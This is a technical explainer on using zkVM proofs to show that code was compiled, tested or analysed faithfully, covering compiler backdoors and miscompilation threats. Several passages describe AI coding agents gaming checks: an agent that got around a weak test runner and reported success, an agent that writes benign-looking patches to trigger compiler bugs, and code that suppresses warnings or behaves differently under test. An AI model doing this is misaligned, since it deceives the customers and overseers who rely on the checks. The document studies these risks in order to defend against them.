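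The method succeeded on all 252 files, but this is weak evidence of how much existing C code it can handle, because Ron and Monperrus chose files that ChibiCC could compile. They set Csmith to avoid volatile variables, packed structures and bit-fields, which their version of ChibiCC doesn't support. They picked files from the two libraries by hand and left out any that relied on inline assembly, complex preprocessor macros or GNU extensions, which are additions to the C language that many projects use.

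They aimed to compile at least ten library files and managed 52. But the largest of the 31 OpenSSL files was under 9 KB, and cryptographic libraries often use inline assembly in their most sensitive routines, for speed or to make the running time independent of secret data. A proof for OpenSSL as a whole would require a compiler that accepts all of its code.

An AI agent could avoid part of this problem by writing code for the compiler that will run in the zkVM. The operator can tell the agent to use only standard C and to check each file with ChibiCC before delivering it. This is easier for new code like parse.c than for an existing library.

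### What the proof leaves out

ChibiCC has no assembler or linker of its own. On an ordinary computer it runs the system's tools for these steps, but a guest can't run other programs, so the receipt covers compilation only as far as assembly.

An operator who delivers a linked program with a receipt for its assembly could therefore cheat in the last two steps. The assembly for parse.c calls `memcpy`, and the linker determines which function that name refers to. The operator could link a version of `memcpy` that copies the bytes and also sends them to a server, or add an object file (a piece of assembled code) with a function that runs at start-up. Either way, every instruction from parse.c would be present and correct in the delivered program.

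To rule this out today, the customer can take the assembly from the receipt, assemble and link it itself, and use the result instead of the operator's file. It then needs an assembler, a linker and a copy of the C library, so it only avoids having to run the compiler. Tools such as BinPro and BinaryAI instead look for similarities between a binary and known source code, but Ron and Monperrus point out that such a match shows only that the binary probably came from that source.

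Headers are another gap. parse.c needs the header `string.h` for `memcpy`, and the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that runs first, pastes the header's text into the file. CosmicTurtle's receipt contains a single source hash. If that hash covers only parse.c and the host supplies the headers, the operator can change the program without touching parse.c, for example by adding this line to a header:

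```c
#define memcpy(d, s, n) memcpy(d, s, (n) + 1)
```

The preprocessor would then turn the copy in parse.c into one that writes one byte too many, and a 256-byte message would overflow the buffer. The hash of parse.c would still match. Most C compilers also accept macro definitions as command-line options, so the options need protection too.

The operator could instead run the preprocessor before the proof and give the guest the expanded text. The hash then covers everything the compiler reads, but it is no longer the hash of parse.c. The customer would have to run the same preprocessor with the same headers to get a matching hash, or read the expanded text, which can be many times longer than parse.c.

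### Proving a whole project

Suppose the agent adds main.c and log.c, and the customer wants a single proof that the final program came from all three files. Ron and Monperrus proved one file at a time and did not attempt this. RISC Zero already has the cryptographic parts, so someone could build the design below with existing tools, though nobody appears to have measured it.

The customer and operator first need a *manifest*, which lists every source file, header and library in the project with its hash, and the options for each compilation. It should also fix anything else that can affect the output, such as the date that C's `__DATE__` macro inserts. The customer computes the manifest's hash from the source it reviewed.

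Three guests then do the work:

| Guest | Runs | Reads | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | once per source file | the source file, its headers and the options | the name and hash of each input, and the hash of the assembly |
| Assembler | once per source file | the assembly | the hashes of the assembly and the object file |
| Linker | once | the manifest, the object files and the libraries | the hashes of the manifest and the finished program |

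The compiler guest publishes file names as well as hashes, since an operator could otherwise swap two headers from the same project. It does not publish the manifest's hash, because a change to log.c would then alter that hash and invalidate the receipts for parse.c and main.c too. The operator therefore needs new compiler and assembler receipts only for files that changed or that include a changed header, and can generate them in parallel on separate machines.

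The linker guest has to confirm that every object file came from a proved compilation. For each source file in the manifest, it looks for a compiler receipt whose inputs match the manifest and an assembler receipt whose input is the assembly the compiler produced. It then hashes the object file and checks that the result matches the hash in the assembler receipt. It must also stop if the operator supplies an object file that doesn't belong to the manifest, because otherwise the operator could add its own start-up function.

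RISC Zero's *Proof Composition* describes how a guest can rely on a receipt without running the verifier. The guest calls `env::verify` with an ImageID and a journal, which adds an *assumption* to the run's record that a valid receipt with that ImageID and journal exists. The call does not check a proof, so the resulting receipt is conditional on that assumption. The document explains that running the verifier inside the guest would not compress the proofs.

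The operator's host must then supply the real receipt. A recursion program called `resolve` checks both proofs, confirms that the second satisfies the assumption in the first, and produces a proof without that assumption. In the three-file project, the linker's receipt would start with six assumptions, one for each of the three compiler receipts and three assembler receipts. After six resolves, the operator has one unconditional receipt, and its proof is about the same size as the proof for one file.

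`resolve` connects runs of different programs, so the compiler, assembler and linker can be separate guests. `join` cannot do this because it combines parts of a single run. According to RISC Zero's documentation for `env::verify`, anyone who verifies the final receipt can be sure that the receipts inside it are also valid.

The linker guest must contain the ImageIDs of the compiler and the assembler as fixed values. If it accepted whatever ImageIDs the host supplied, the operator could write a fake compiler that publishes arbitrary hashes and produce a valid receipt for it. Fixing the values also makes the linker's ImageID depend on the other two, so the customer checks one ImageID, compares one manifest hash, and computes one hash from the program it received.

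If the program loads the C library when it starts, `memcpy` comes from the customer's own computer and the proof need not cover it. If the operator links the library into the program instead, the manifest must name an exact copy of the library. This fixes which `memcpy` the program uses but doesn't prove what source it was compiled from. To prove that, the operator would have to compile all the library's files with proofs, but C libraries use inline assembly and GNU extensions, which Ron and Monperrus had to avoid.

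Someone would also have to adapt an assembler and a linker to run as guests. Both normally read and write files, and a guest has no file system, so the host would have to pass in every file as data. This is ordinary engineering work. An assembler mostly encodes instructions one by one, so its proof should be short compared with the compiler's. The linker's is harder to predict because one run has to handle the whole finished program, and the work grows with the program's size.

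### Why smart-contract platforms still recompile

There seems to be no published replication of the ChibiCC experiment yet, and no published case of another widely used compiler running inside a zkVM. Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) would be a natural place to look, because their users often have to trust code they can see only in compiled form.

Developers write most Ethereum contracts in Solidity, but the blockchain stores only the compiled bytecode. The Sourcify service checks whether a contract matches its published source by recompiling the source and comparing the result with the bytecode on the blockchain. The person requesting the check supplies the contract's address and a metadata file that records the compiler version and settings, much as the manifest above does. Recompiling works well here because the source is public, the compiler gives the same result each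 time, and one service can do the work for everyone who trusts it.

Source verification has been harder on Stellar, another blockchain. Stellar Community Foundation's *Verified Stellar Sources*, a funding proposal from two software companies, notes that contracts there cannot prove that their bytecode came from the source that users see. An existing type of signed statement shows that a build ran from a certain code repository, but not that the displayed source matches the bytecode. Stellar's developer site removed its source tab because of this gap. The companies propose a network of independent services that check contracts and keep a shared record of their results on the blockchain.

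A proof would be useful when one contract must determine whether another can be trusted. Running the Solidity compiler in a contract isn't practical, and using Sourcify's answer requires trusting Sourcify. The contract could instead check a Groth16 receipt for a run of the compiler, using the verifier contract that RISC Zero already provides, and compare the bytecode hash in the receipt with the hash of the code at the other contract's address. Someone would first have to get the Solidity compiler, a much larger program than ChibiCC, to run as a guest.

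## Choosing a compiler that the proof can rest on

A receipt for parse.c identifies the compiler that ran, but the receipt is still valid if the agreed copy of ChibiCC contains a backdoor or a bug that drops the length check. The customer therefore needs a reason outside the proof to trust the compiler.

ChibiCC has only about 10,000 lines of source, so one engineer could read all of it. But the guest is a binary, so reading the source helps only if the binary matches it.

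### Backdoors that leave no trace in the source

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described how a compiler binary can contain a backdoor when its source contains none.

He began with a harmless case. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, character number 11. Suppose a C compiler is written in C and doesn't yet accept `\v`. A programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, and each new compiler binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

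A backdoor can travel the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled version accept a password he knew.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this source, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

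Anyone who used that binary to recompile the clean source got another backdoored compiler. Thompson wrote that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels.

Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation on this attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces the idea to a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts how Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs. A mistake in Thompson's code made the compiler grow by one byte at every recompilation, and the group noticed. They experimented with the compiler until the backdoor stopped copying itself, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what it was.

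Attackers can do a lot of damage without a self-copying backdoor. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The security firm FireEye estimated that the tampered copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

### Where the problem enters a compilation proof

Ron and Monperrus built the ChibiCC guest with an ordinary GCC that generates RISC-V code. A backdoored GCC could recognise ChibiCC's source and add code that makes the guest leave out length checks. ChibiCC's source and parse.c would both be clean, and the receipt would still pass verification.

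Proving GCC's run as well would still leave the proof dependent on another compiler, the one that builds the GCC guest. ChibiCC can't build its own guest either, because it outputs x86-64 assembly and the guest must be RISC-V.

Ron and Monperrus stop this regress at the handshake and suggest two methods for it. In the first, the customer and the operator each build the compiler from the same source and check that the binaries are identical. This doesn't detect Thompson's attack if both use the same backdoored GCC. In the second, the operator builds the compiler and sends the binary to the customer. Ron and Monperrus call this the practical option because it avoids the infinite regress.

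It does so by trusting the operator, whom the proof was supposed to keep honest. An operator who supplies a backdoored ChibiCC at the handshake gets valid receipts from then on. Ron and Monperrus's compiler-substitution test doesn't cover this, because the test replaces the compiler only after both sides have agreed on one.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Diverse double-compiling* is a way to check that a compiler binary matches its source. Henry Spencer proposed it in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. It uses a second, unrelated compiler. For the ChibiCC guest, the steps would be:

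1. Compile the source of the GCC that built the guest, using an unrelated compiler such as Clang. This gives a second GCC binary.
2. Use the second GCC to build the guest from ChibiCC's source, with the same options as before.
3. Compute the new guest's ImageID and compare it with the agreed one.

The two GCC binaries will differ, because Clang and the compiler that built the original GCC choose different instructions. But both binaries implement the same source code, so they should give the same output for the same input. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers will almost certainly produce different binaries from a program that prints the result of 2 + 2, but both binaries will print 4.

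If the original GCC added something to the guest that is in neither GCC's source nor ChibiCC's, the second GCC won't add it and the ImageIDs will differ. To make them match, an attacker would also have to put a backdoor into Clang that makes the second GCC add the same bytes. The customer can choose the unrelated compiler after the attack, so the attacker would have to guess the choice in advance.

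Wheeler formally proves that, under certain assumptions, a match means the binary corresponds to its source. The main assumptions are that the unrelated compiler contains nothing that affects this compilation, that it treats the language as GCC's source expects, and that GCC always gives the same output for the same input. If both guest builds share a library or tool, such as the C library binary or the linker, a backdoor in it will appear in both and the ImageIDs will still match.

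The largest compiler Wheeler tested was GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's C compiler as the unrelated one. The final binaries were identical, but only after a lot of work. Earlier attempts to check Fedora Linux's GCC had failed because the project did not record enough information to rebuild it. Intel's compiler rejected the source of three newer GCC versions. The build directory's path had to be the same each time because it ended up in the binary. The results still differed until Wheeler discovered that GCC's build process did not fully rebuild one of its own libraries.

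Wheeler also tested diverse double-compiling on a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The compiler had passed the usual test of recompiling itself and getting the same binary, but diverse double-compiling produced a different binary. The difference was code that looked for a login program.

A mismatch between binaries doesn't always mean an attack. When Wheeler tested TinyCC, a small C compiler, the binaries differed because TinyCC stored ten-byte numbers in twelve-byte slots and never set the last two bytes.

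A match shows only that the guest corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read that source, which for the ChibiCC guest includes the millions of lines of GCC's source. As an example of what the method would miss, Wheeler cites a 2016 discovery that Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding telemetry calls to the programs it compiled.

A different approach is to start from a program small enough to check by hand. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how this Linux distribution builds its tools from a 357-byte binary that turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. That binary builds a slightly more capable tool, and the chain continues through a simple C compiler called GNU Mes and a modified TinyCC to GCC. Developers have also applied diverse double-compiling to GNU Mes, building it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and getting identical binaries.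 Wheeler welcomes this but notes that the three checks were not very diverse, since they all relied on GCC and shared other components.

### Honest bugs

Even a compiler that isn't malicious can produce wrong code. This can affect a compilation proof if ChibiCC translates parse.c incorrectly, or if GCC translates ChibiCC incorrectly and produces a guest that doesn't do what ChibiCC's source describes.

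Tan and colleagues studied bugs in the compiler that builds Rust guests. They collected 88 known miscompilations that a Rust program can trigger, 28 of them from the issue tracker of the Rust compiler, rustc. The other 60 came from a list of 124 LLVM bugs, most of which had only a test case in LLVM's intermediate form. An AI agent tried to write a Rust program that triggered each of the 124 and succeeded for these 60, at a median cost of about $15 per bug.

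For each bug, they built two compilers that were identical except that one included the fix. They compiled the triggering program with both and ran the two guests in SP1 and Jolt. They counted a bug as reproduced if the guest from the buggy compiler committed a wrong output and the guest from the fixed compiler committed the right one.

| Source of the bug | Bugs tested | Wrong output on SP1 | Wrong output on Jolt |
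|---|---|---|---|
| rustc issue tracker | 28 | 15 | 15 |
| LLVM issue tracker | 60 | 33 | 31 |
| Total | 88 | 48 | 46 |

They did not generate proofs, which would have taken a lot of compute. A zkVM proves whatever its executor did, so the proof would cover the wrong output. This was always the case in early experiments where they did generate proofs.

The figure of 48 out of 88 overstates how often LLVM bugs reach a guest, because it leaves out the 64 LLVM bugs for which the agent found no suitable Rust program. About a quarter of all 124 candidate LLVM bugs gave a wrong output on SP1. Most of the tested bugs that did not reproduce have no effect on zkVM guests, often because they need processor features that these zkVMs lack, such as vector instructions.

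Real guests rarely contain code that triggers these bugs. Tan and colleagues took 13 guests from 10 SP1 projects and tried to build each one with the buggy and fixed compilers for all 48 bugs, a total of 624 combinations. The guest did not build in 72 of them. In 447 of the remaining 552, the two compilers produced identical binaries, so no input could reveal a difference.

In 9 more cases, the binaries differed only in where code and data were placed. The other 96 had different instructions but gave the same output on every input tried. The evidence for these 96 is weaker because each guest was tested on 1 to 83 inputs, without fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs).

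### Patches that trigger a bug on purpose

The results change if someone writes code to trigger a particular compiler bug. Tan and colleagues consider an attacker who can propose changes to a guest's source but does not control the build. They gave an AI agent 20 SP1 projects, one at a time, together with the list of bugs. The agent had to write a patch that looked like an ordinary improvement and preserved the source's behaviour, but that the buggy compiler would miscompile.

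It succeeded for 12 of the 366 combinations of project and bug it tried, across 11 of the 20 projects. The median cost was about $40 per project. In four cases the guest committed a wrong output. In one of these, an Ethereum client rejected a valid block, and in another, a bridge between blockchains published a damaged list of validators. In the other eight, the guest crashed on a valid input, so nobody could prove the correct result.

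The 3% success rate probably understates the risk. In 117 of the failures, the compiler pair could not build the project, so the agent never looked for a patch. Excluding those, it succeeded about once in 20 attempts, and a real attacker could spend far more than $40. On the other hand, the 12 successes came from only five bugs, and one bug accounted for seven of them. The agent could read reports from its earlier runs, so it may have reused what had worked.

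Tan and colleagues checked each success themselves and rejected one whose patch a reviewer would probably have found suspicious. They did not submit any patches, for ethical reasons, so the study does not measure how many of them maintainers would accept.

The patches were small. The two printed in the paper add 33 and 44 lines, with comments offering a plausible reason for the change. As with the photo editor, neither careful review nor a mathematical proof about the source can expose the problem, because the source is correct and the error appears only when the buggy compiler translates it.

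This threat also applies to code from an AI agent. Whoever controls the agent chooses the text of parse.c, and the handshake determines which compiler is used. If the agreed compiler has a bug that sometimes removes a necessary comparison, the agent could write the length check in a form that triggers the bug. The customer would read a correct parse.c and receive a valid proof for assembly that lacks the check.

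Tan and colleagues advise zkVM developers to track the known miscompilations in the compilers they ship, add the fixes that matter for their target, and publish a list of the bugs that remain.

They advise maintainers of guests to build every change with both the pinned compiler and one that has recent fixes. If the binaries differ, a reviewer can look at the source behind the difference. This works best if the second compiler is the same version with only the fixes added, because a newer release contains many other changes, and most of the resulting differences would be unrelated to bugs.

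None of this helps against a bug that only the attacker knows about, because there is no fix to compare with. The study could not measure such bugs, and Tan and colleagues consider them the more dangerous kind. Compiling the code with two unrelated compilers and comparing what the programs do is a partial defence. It can reveal an unknown bug only if a test input triggers it, and an attacker can choose a bug that affects a single value.

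### Verified compilers

A *verified compiler* comes with a mathematical proof that the code it generates behaves as the source specifies. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles a large part of C. Its developers wrote most of it in the Coq proof assistant, now called Rocq, and proved it correct there. An optimisation that wrongly removed the length check from parse.c would contradict the theorem.

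The theorem assumes that the source program avoids *undefined behaviour*, operations for which the C standard sets no rules, such as reading beyond the end of an array. parse.c does this when a message is shorter than its length field indicates, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about how the compiled program behaves. The theorem also covers compilation only as far as assembly, so the customer still has to trust an assembler and a linker.

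Thompson's problem also applies to CompCert, because an ordinary OCaml compiler produces its binary. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of Standard ML, addresses this by compiling itself inside a proof assistant, so its correctness theorem covers the compiler's binary.

Wheeler suggests using a verified compiler as the unrelated one in diverse double-compiling. Such a compiler could be slow and lack features, since it only has to compile one program. But the verified compiler CompCert accepts only C, and current versions of GCC are written in C++, so CompCert could not check the GCC that built the ChibiCC guest. If CompCert accepts ChibiCC's source, it might build the guest directly, which would remove GCC's optimiser from what the customer has to trust.

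No verified compiler exists for Rust, the usual language for guest programs. Tan and colleagues point out that Rust doesn't yet have a complete formal definition for such a compiler to follow. Guest programs also include many libraries, and each zkVM has its own compilation target and often its own version of the compiler.

### The performance objection and replies to it

Slow code takes longer to prove because the guest executes more instructions. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* reports, from CompCert's website, that code compiled with CompCert is about 10% slower than GCC 4's at optimisation level 1 and 20% slower at level 3. The post describes this as a blocker for projects that want to prove a whole Ethereum block within seconds. Code compiled with CakeML also performs garbage collection (automatic clean-up of unused memory), which the prover would have to prove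 too.

The objection is weaker for compilation proofs. If CompCert itself runs as the guest, the computation needed for the proof depends on how many instructions CompCert executes while compiling. The speed of the code it generates affects only the customer's program.

If CompCert builds the ChibiCC guest instead, its slower code makes the guest take longer to prove. The slowdown figures come from ordinary processors, so they are only a rough guide to proving time. If proving took 20% longer, a typical proof from Ron and Monperrus's experiment would take about 95 seconds instead of 79, which is acceptable for a release that an operator proves once.

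zkSecurity's post has a more radical reply, which is to do without the compiler. Its author has AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly, along with Lean proofs that the assembly is correct. One example adds two 256-bit numbers in 30 instructions. Its specification requires the sum to replace one of the two numbers in memory, and the Lean proof takes about 20 lines. The author argues that assembly is easier to reason about than C because it has only registers and memory, with none of C's undefined behaviour.

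The project covers parts of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs Ethereum's smart contracts. The post doesn't compare its speed with that of compiled code, so it is unclear whether this approach answers the performance objection.

Small languages designed for verification fall between these approaches. zkSecurity mentions bedrock2 and Jasmin, which focuses on cryptography. Both languages have verified compilers for RISC-V-like targets. An agent could write new code in such a language, but existing C or Rust code would need a rewrite.

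### Checking one compilation at a time

*Translation validation* checks the result of a single compilation. A separate program, the validator, compares the code before and after translation and tries to prove that both behave the same on every input. The compiler can then have bugs, as long as they don't affect this output.

A compiler might turn the condition `n > 256` in parse.c into `n >= 257`, and a validator could show that the two agree for every value of n. A buggy compiler might instead produce `(n >> 8) != 0`, which tests whether n needs more than eight bits. The validator would look for a value on which the two disagree and find 256, which the original accepts and the new version rejects.

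Tan and colleagues consider zkVM guests good candidates for this method because a guest is one fixed binary that developers rarely rebuild, so they can spend hours checking it. Validators have difficulty with loops and complicated uses of memory, so they may fail to confirm a correct translation. Rust's lack of a formal definition is a problem here too. A validator could start from LLVM IR, but it would then miss bugs in rustc's earlier steps, which account for up to 12 of the 48 bugs that reproduced on SP1.

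### Verified and certifying compilers inside a zkVM

If CompCert ran as the guest, the receipt would show that it compiled parse.c to this assembly. CompCert's correctness theorem would then assure the customer that the assembly behaves like the source wherever the source has defined behaviour. The guest binary would still have to match the CompCert that its developers verified, which diverse double-compiling could help to check.

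Ron and Monperrus propose a variant with a *certifying compiler*, which produces proof-carrying code, meaning compiled code that comes with a proof about the program. The customer then doesn't have to trust the compiler for the proven property, for example that the assembly never writes outside the buffer. A backdoored compiler could still add any behaviour that the safety policy does not forbid.

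Both combinations are only proposals so far.

### A procedure for choosing and pinning a compiler

1. **Choose the simplest compiler that can handle the code.** For new C code, try CompCert or a small compiler such as ChibiCC. For Rust, use the zkVM's official toolchain, which means accepting rustc and LLVM as part of the trusted base.
2. **Record everything that goes into the guest.** This includes the compiler's source, the compiler that built it, the assembler, the linker, the libraries and all the options. Without this record, nobody can repeat the build or apply diverse double-compiling.
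3. **Build the guest independently.** The customer, or an auditor it trusts, should build the guest and compare ImageIDs. For high-stakes software, they should also use diverse double-compiling. Accepting a binary from the operator should be a last resort.
4. **Look up known miscompilations.** Check both the compiler inside the guest and the compiler that built it. Add the fixes that affect the target, rebuild the guest, and list the bugs that remain.
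5. **Test the guest against an ordinary build.** Compile the same files with the guest and with the same compiler on an ordinary computer, and compare the assembly. Then compile random programs with an unrelated compiler as well and compare what the programs do.
6. **Fix the ImageID in the verifier.** Decide who may change it, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for each new version. Check existing source against the new compiler too, because an attacker can get a harmless-looking patch accepted and wait for an update that brings in the bug it needs.

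## Proving that code passed tests or an automated analysis

Running a test suite is a computation, like running a compiler, so the operator can prove it in the same way. The test runner becomes the guest, and the receipt shows that the code with hash h passed. The method also works for a type checker or a static analyser (a program that searches code for bugs without running it). Nobody seems to have published measurements of this method on an ordinary test suite for AI-written code. The closest real case is a proof about quantum computing that Google published in 2026.

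### A test runner as the guest

For parse.c, a simplified guest could look like this:

```rust
let source = read_private_input();
let program = compile(&source);
let mut random = Shake256::from_seed(&source);
for _ in 0..8828 {
    let message = make_message(&mut random);
    assert!(run(&program, &message) == expected(&message));
}
commit(sha256(&source));
```

The guest reads parse.c as private data, compiles it and runs it on 8,828 messages. The correct answers come from `expected`, a short reference parser that follows the specification the customer agreed to. If any answer is wrong, the guest stops and the operator gets no receipt for a successful run. A receipt for a successful run therefore shows that the code passed every test, and it reveals nothing else about the code except its hash.

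The operator could instead compile parse.c into the guest beforehand. The program identifier would then change with every version of the file, and a customer who isn't allowed to see the code couldn't tell whether the guest tested anything. If the guest reads the source as input, one public guest works for every version, but it needs a compiler and an interpreter for the compiler's output. Ron and Monperrus showed that a small C compiler can run as a guest.

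An interpreter executes many instructions for each one it imitates, so the proof takes more computation, but the interpreter can check every memory access. If parse.c contained the faulty line `buf[n] = 0`, for example, a length of 256 would make it write one byte past the end of the 256-byte buffer. The return value and the buffer's contents would still be correct, so the test would pass unless the runner detected the extra write.

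If the customer has its own test suite, the guest also reads that and publishes its hash, which the customer compares with the hash of its copy. The customer should also review the runner, because a coding agent may exploit a weak one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of building security software with AI coding agents, describes a case where the agent got around a weak check and reported success.

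### Who picks the inputs

The guest above derives the test messages from the source file, because an operator who chose them could pick easy ones, and an agent that knew a fixed list could write code to fit it. The guest again uses the Fiat–Shamir method, this time with SHAKE256, a hash function with output of any length, so any edit to the file changes every test.

If the code fails on 1% of possible messages, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the problem is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. That would be acceptable for a single attempt, but the operator can retry in private. Each time it adds a space to the end of parse.c, it gets a new set of tests, which it can run on an ordinary computer without generating a proof. On average, it needs about 23,000 versions to find one that passes. A failing version takes about 100 tests to fail on average, so the search takes about 2.3 million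 runs of a tiny parser, which a laptop can do in seconds. The operator then generates a proof only for the version that passes.

The remedy is to make the chance so small that retrying is hopeless. Cryptographers usually aim for 2⁻¹²⁸, and the number of tests needed depends on how often the code fails:

| Share of messages on which the code fails | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for 2⁻¹²⁸ |
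|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 in 100,000 | 8,828 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 89,000 |
| 1 in 65,536 (one bad length) | 98.5% | about 5.8 million |
| 1 in 2⁶⁴ (one eight-byte trigger) | almost 100% | about 1.6 × 10²¹ |

The customer can avoid needing so many tests by sending a random number after the operator has committed to the code. The guest publishes this number and mixes it into the seed. The operator then gets one attempt for each number, so 1,000 tests leave a risk of 4 in 100,000. However, a third party has to trust that the customer chose the number at random and only after the commitment.

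### What random tests miss

A result such as "correct on at least 99% of messages" depends on how the guest generates the messages. If every byte is random, the length field is 256 or less in 0.4% of messages, and the parser should reject all the others. A parser that always returns −1 would therefore be correct on at least 99.6% of messages. The generator should choose many lengths close to 256 and include messages shorter than their length field indicates.

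For some inputs, the guest could try every value instead of sampling. The length field has only 65,536 possible values, so trying them all would be certain to find the bug at 256.

Neither approach finds a trigger planted on purpose. The chance that any of 8,828 random messages sets off the eight-byte trigger that makes parse.c open a network connection is about 5 in 10¹⁶, and trying every eight-byte value is impossible. Code can also behave well only while it is being tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently under test conditions. A parser could do something similar by checking for signs that it is running in a guest, such as a missing operating system.

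### Running an analyser instead

A static analyser can cover inputs that no test tries. One common technique, *abstract interpretation*, tracks descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of the values themselves. For parse.c, it starts with n between 0 and 65,535. After the line that checks the length, n is between 0 and 256, so the copy always fits in the buffer. Without that line, n could still be as large as 65,535, and the analyser raises an alarm. It also catches the error in `buf[n] = 0`, because n can be 256, which is one past the last index.

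Programs with loops can require many passes before the ranges stop changing. The operator can do those passes outside the zkVM and give the guest the final ranges, so the guest needs only one more pass to confirm that every value still falls inside them.

An analysis that covers every input can raise false alarms. Suppose the agent fixes the bug that lets the parser read past the end of a message by adding a check that n + 2 is no larger than m, the number of bytes that arrived. An analyser that tracks only a range for each variable separately can't represent this relation between n and m, so it would still report a possible bad read. The operator then could not produce the proof, even though the code would be correct.

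The idea of proving an analysis without showing the code predates the current zkVMs. Fang, Darais and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis*, designed proof schemes specifically for abstract interpretation, which were much cheaper than translating the usual algorithms directly. They reported two headline results with different analyses and different proof systems:

| | Control-flow analysis | Taint analysis |
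|---|---|---|
| What it works out | the order in which parts of the program can run | where untrusted data can reach |
| Program size | 2,000 lines | 12,800 lines |
| Time to prove | 1,738 s | 406 s |
| Proof size | 128 bytes | 282 KB |
| Time to verify | 1.4 ms | 66 s |

The proof system used for the taint analysis needs no trusted setup, but verification is far slower. The two columns don't show how overhead grows with program size, because the analysis and the proof system also differ between them.

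A proof that an analyser found nothing is useful only to the extent that the analyser can find problems. *Broken by Default* (2026) compared six industry tools on AI-generated code whose vulnerabilities had been confirmed with Z3, an automated logic solver. Together the tools flagged 7.6% of the code samples and missed 97.8% of the confirmed vulnerabilities. The AI models did better when reviewing their own code, identifying 70 of 89 confirmed vulnerabilities, but a proof of such a review would have to cover the model's computation.

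Many analysers also let programmers silence a warning with a comment in the code. An agent could add one beside the faulty line and get a clean report, so the guest should ignore such comments. The customer also needs to specify the analyser's version and settings, as it does the compiler's options.

*Model checking* examines every sequence of states a system can go through. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) proves the result of such a check while keeping the system secret and the specification public. One example is the start of a network connection, where one side waits for a reply, waits up to twice as long after each failure and gives up after three attempts. The waiting times are at most 63, 127 and 255 units, so the total is at most 445.

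The prover publishes a *ranking function*, which gives each state an upper limit on how much waiting can still follow. Anyone can use it to work out which steps would break the rule, such as a step that waits without lowering the limit. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the secret system contains none of those steps. The published function can reveal something about the system, and Berrang and colleagues leave the user to choose a safe one.

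Their general method handled systems with up to about 4,000 states in two hours. A method for systems made of simple linear rules reached about two million states. The 256-byte buffer in parse.c alone has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible contents, so these methods currently suit a small model of a protocol better than a whole program.

Most recent work on zero-knowledge auditing concerns AI models, not the code they write. The framework of Scaramuzza and colleagues covers a model's data preparation, training, answers and monitoring in use. They found that the overhead of coordinating the proofs stays stable as models grow, and they recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand. Proving that each release of a parser passed its tests would fit that pattern.

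### Proving that a bug exists

Passing tests never shows that a parser has no bugs, but one message that breaks it shows that it has at least one. Someone who finds such a message may want to convince others that the bug exists without publishing the message, because attackers could use it before the operator fixes the code.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for proving that a program with public source code has a memory bug, while keeping the input that triggers it secret. The tool translates the program for a simple simulated processor, which sets a flag if the run reads or writes out of bounds, uses memory after releasing it, releases it twice or uses it before storing anything there. The proof shows that the prover knows an input for which the run is valid and the flag ends up set.

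The tool proved three real vulnerabilities in old versions of widely used software. Two were buffer overflows in the graphics libraries GRIT and FFmpeg, and the third was Heartbleed in OpenSSL. For Heartbleed, Cuéllar and colleagues had to define a leak. A program leaks if two runs that differ only in secret data produce different public outputs. Heartbleed meets this definition because it lets parse.c read beyond the end of a message, so a different password in memory gives a different result in the buffer.

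Cheesecloth marks data as leaked only when the leak is certain, so it may miss some leaks. Ordinary taint analysis would not have been enough, because it reports that a program *may* leak. For example, it would flag a function that returns `secret` if `secret` is true and the opposite of `secret` otherwise, although that function always returns true and reveals nothing.

Cheesecloth's evaluation used a protocol in which the prover and verifier exchange messages, so the analyst must run it separately with each verifier. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), a survey, describes a version for Ethereum that would produce a proof anyone can check. It would publish fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after an attack and hide the transactions in between. The survey gives no measurements of this version.

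### Google's withheld circuits

Cheesecloth was used to prove the existence of vulnerabilities that were already public. In March 2026, a group led by Google announced a new attack while keeping its details secret. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. They withheld their designs to avoid helping attackers, and published proofs made with the SP1 zkVM to give others a reason to believe the estimate.

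The designs are *quantum circuits*, sequences of operations on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The proofs cover two circuits for one step of the attack, adding two points on the elliptic curve secp256k1. Each proof states that the prover has a circuit with a given hash that stays within these limits and gives the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs:

| Limit | Circuit with few qubits | Circuit with few gates |
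|---|---|---|
| Toffoli-type gates (the costliest operations) | 2,700,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Logical (error-corrected) qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 |

The guest is a test runner like the one for parse.c. It publishes the circuit's hash and the limits, and derives the test inputs from the secret circuit with SHAKE256. It then simulates the circuit on each input and stops if an answer is wrong or a count exceeds its limit. The gate count is an average over the test runs, because some gates run only under certain conditions. An ordinary computer can simulate these circuits because they use only a restricted set of quantum operations.

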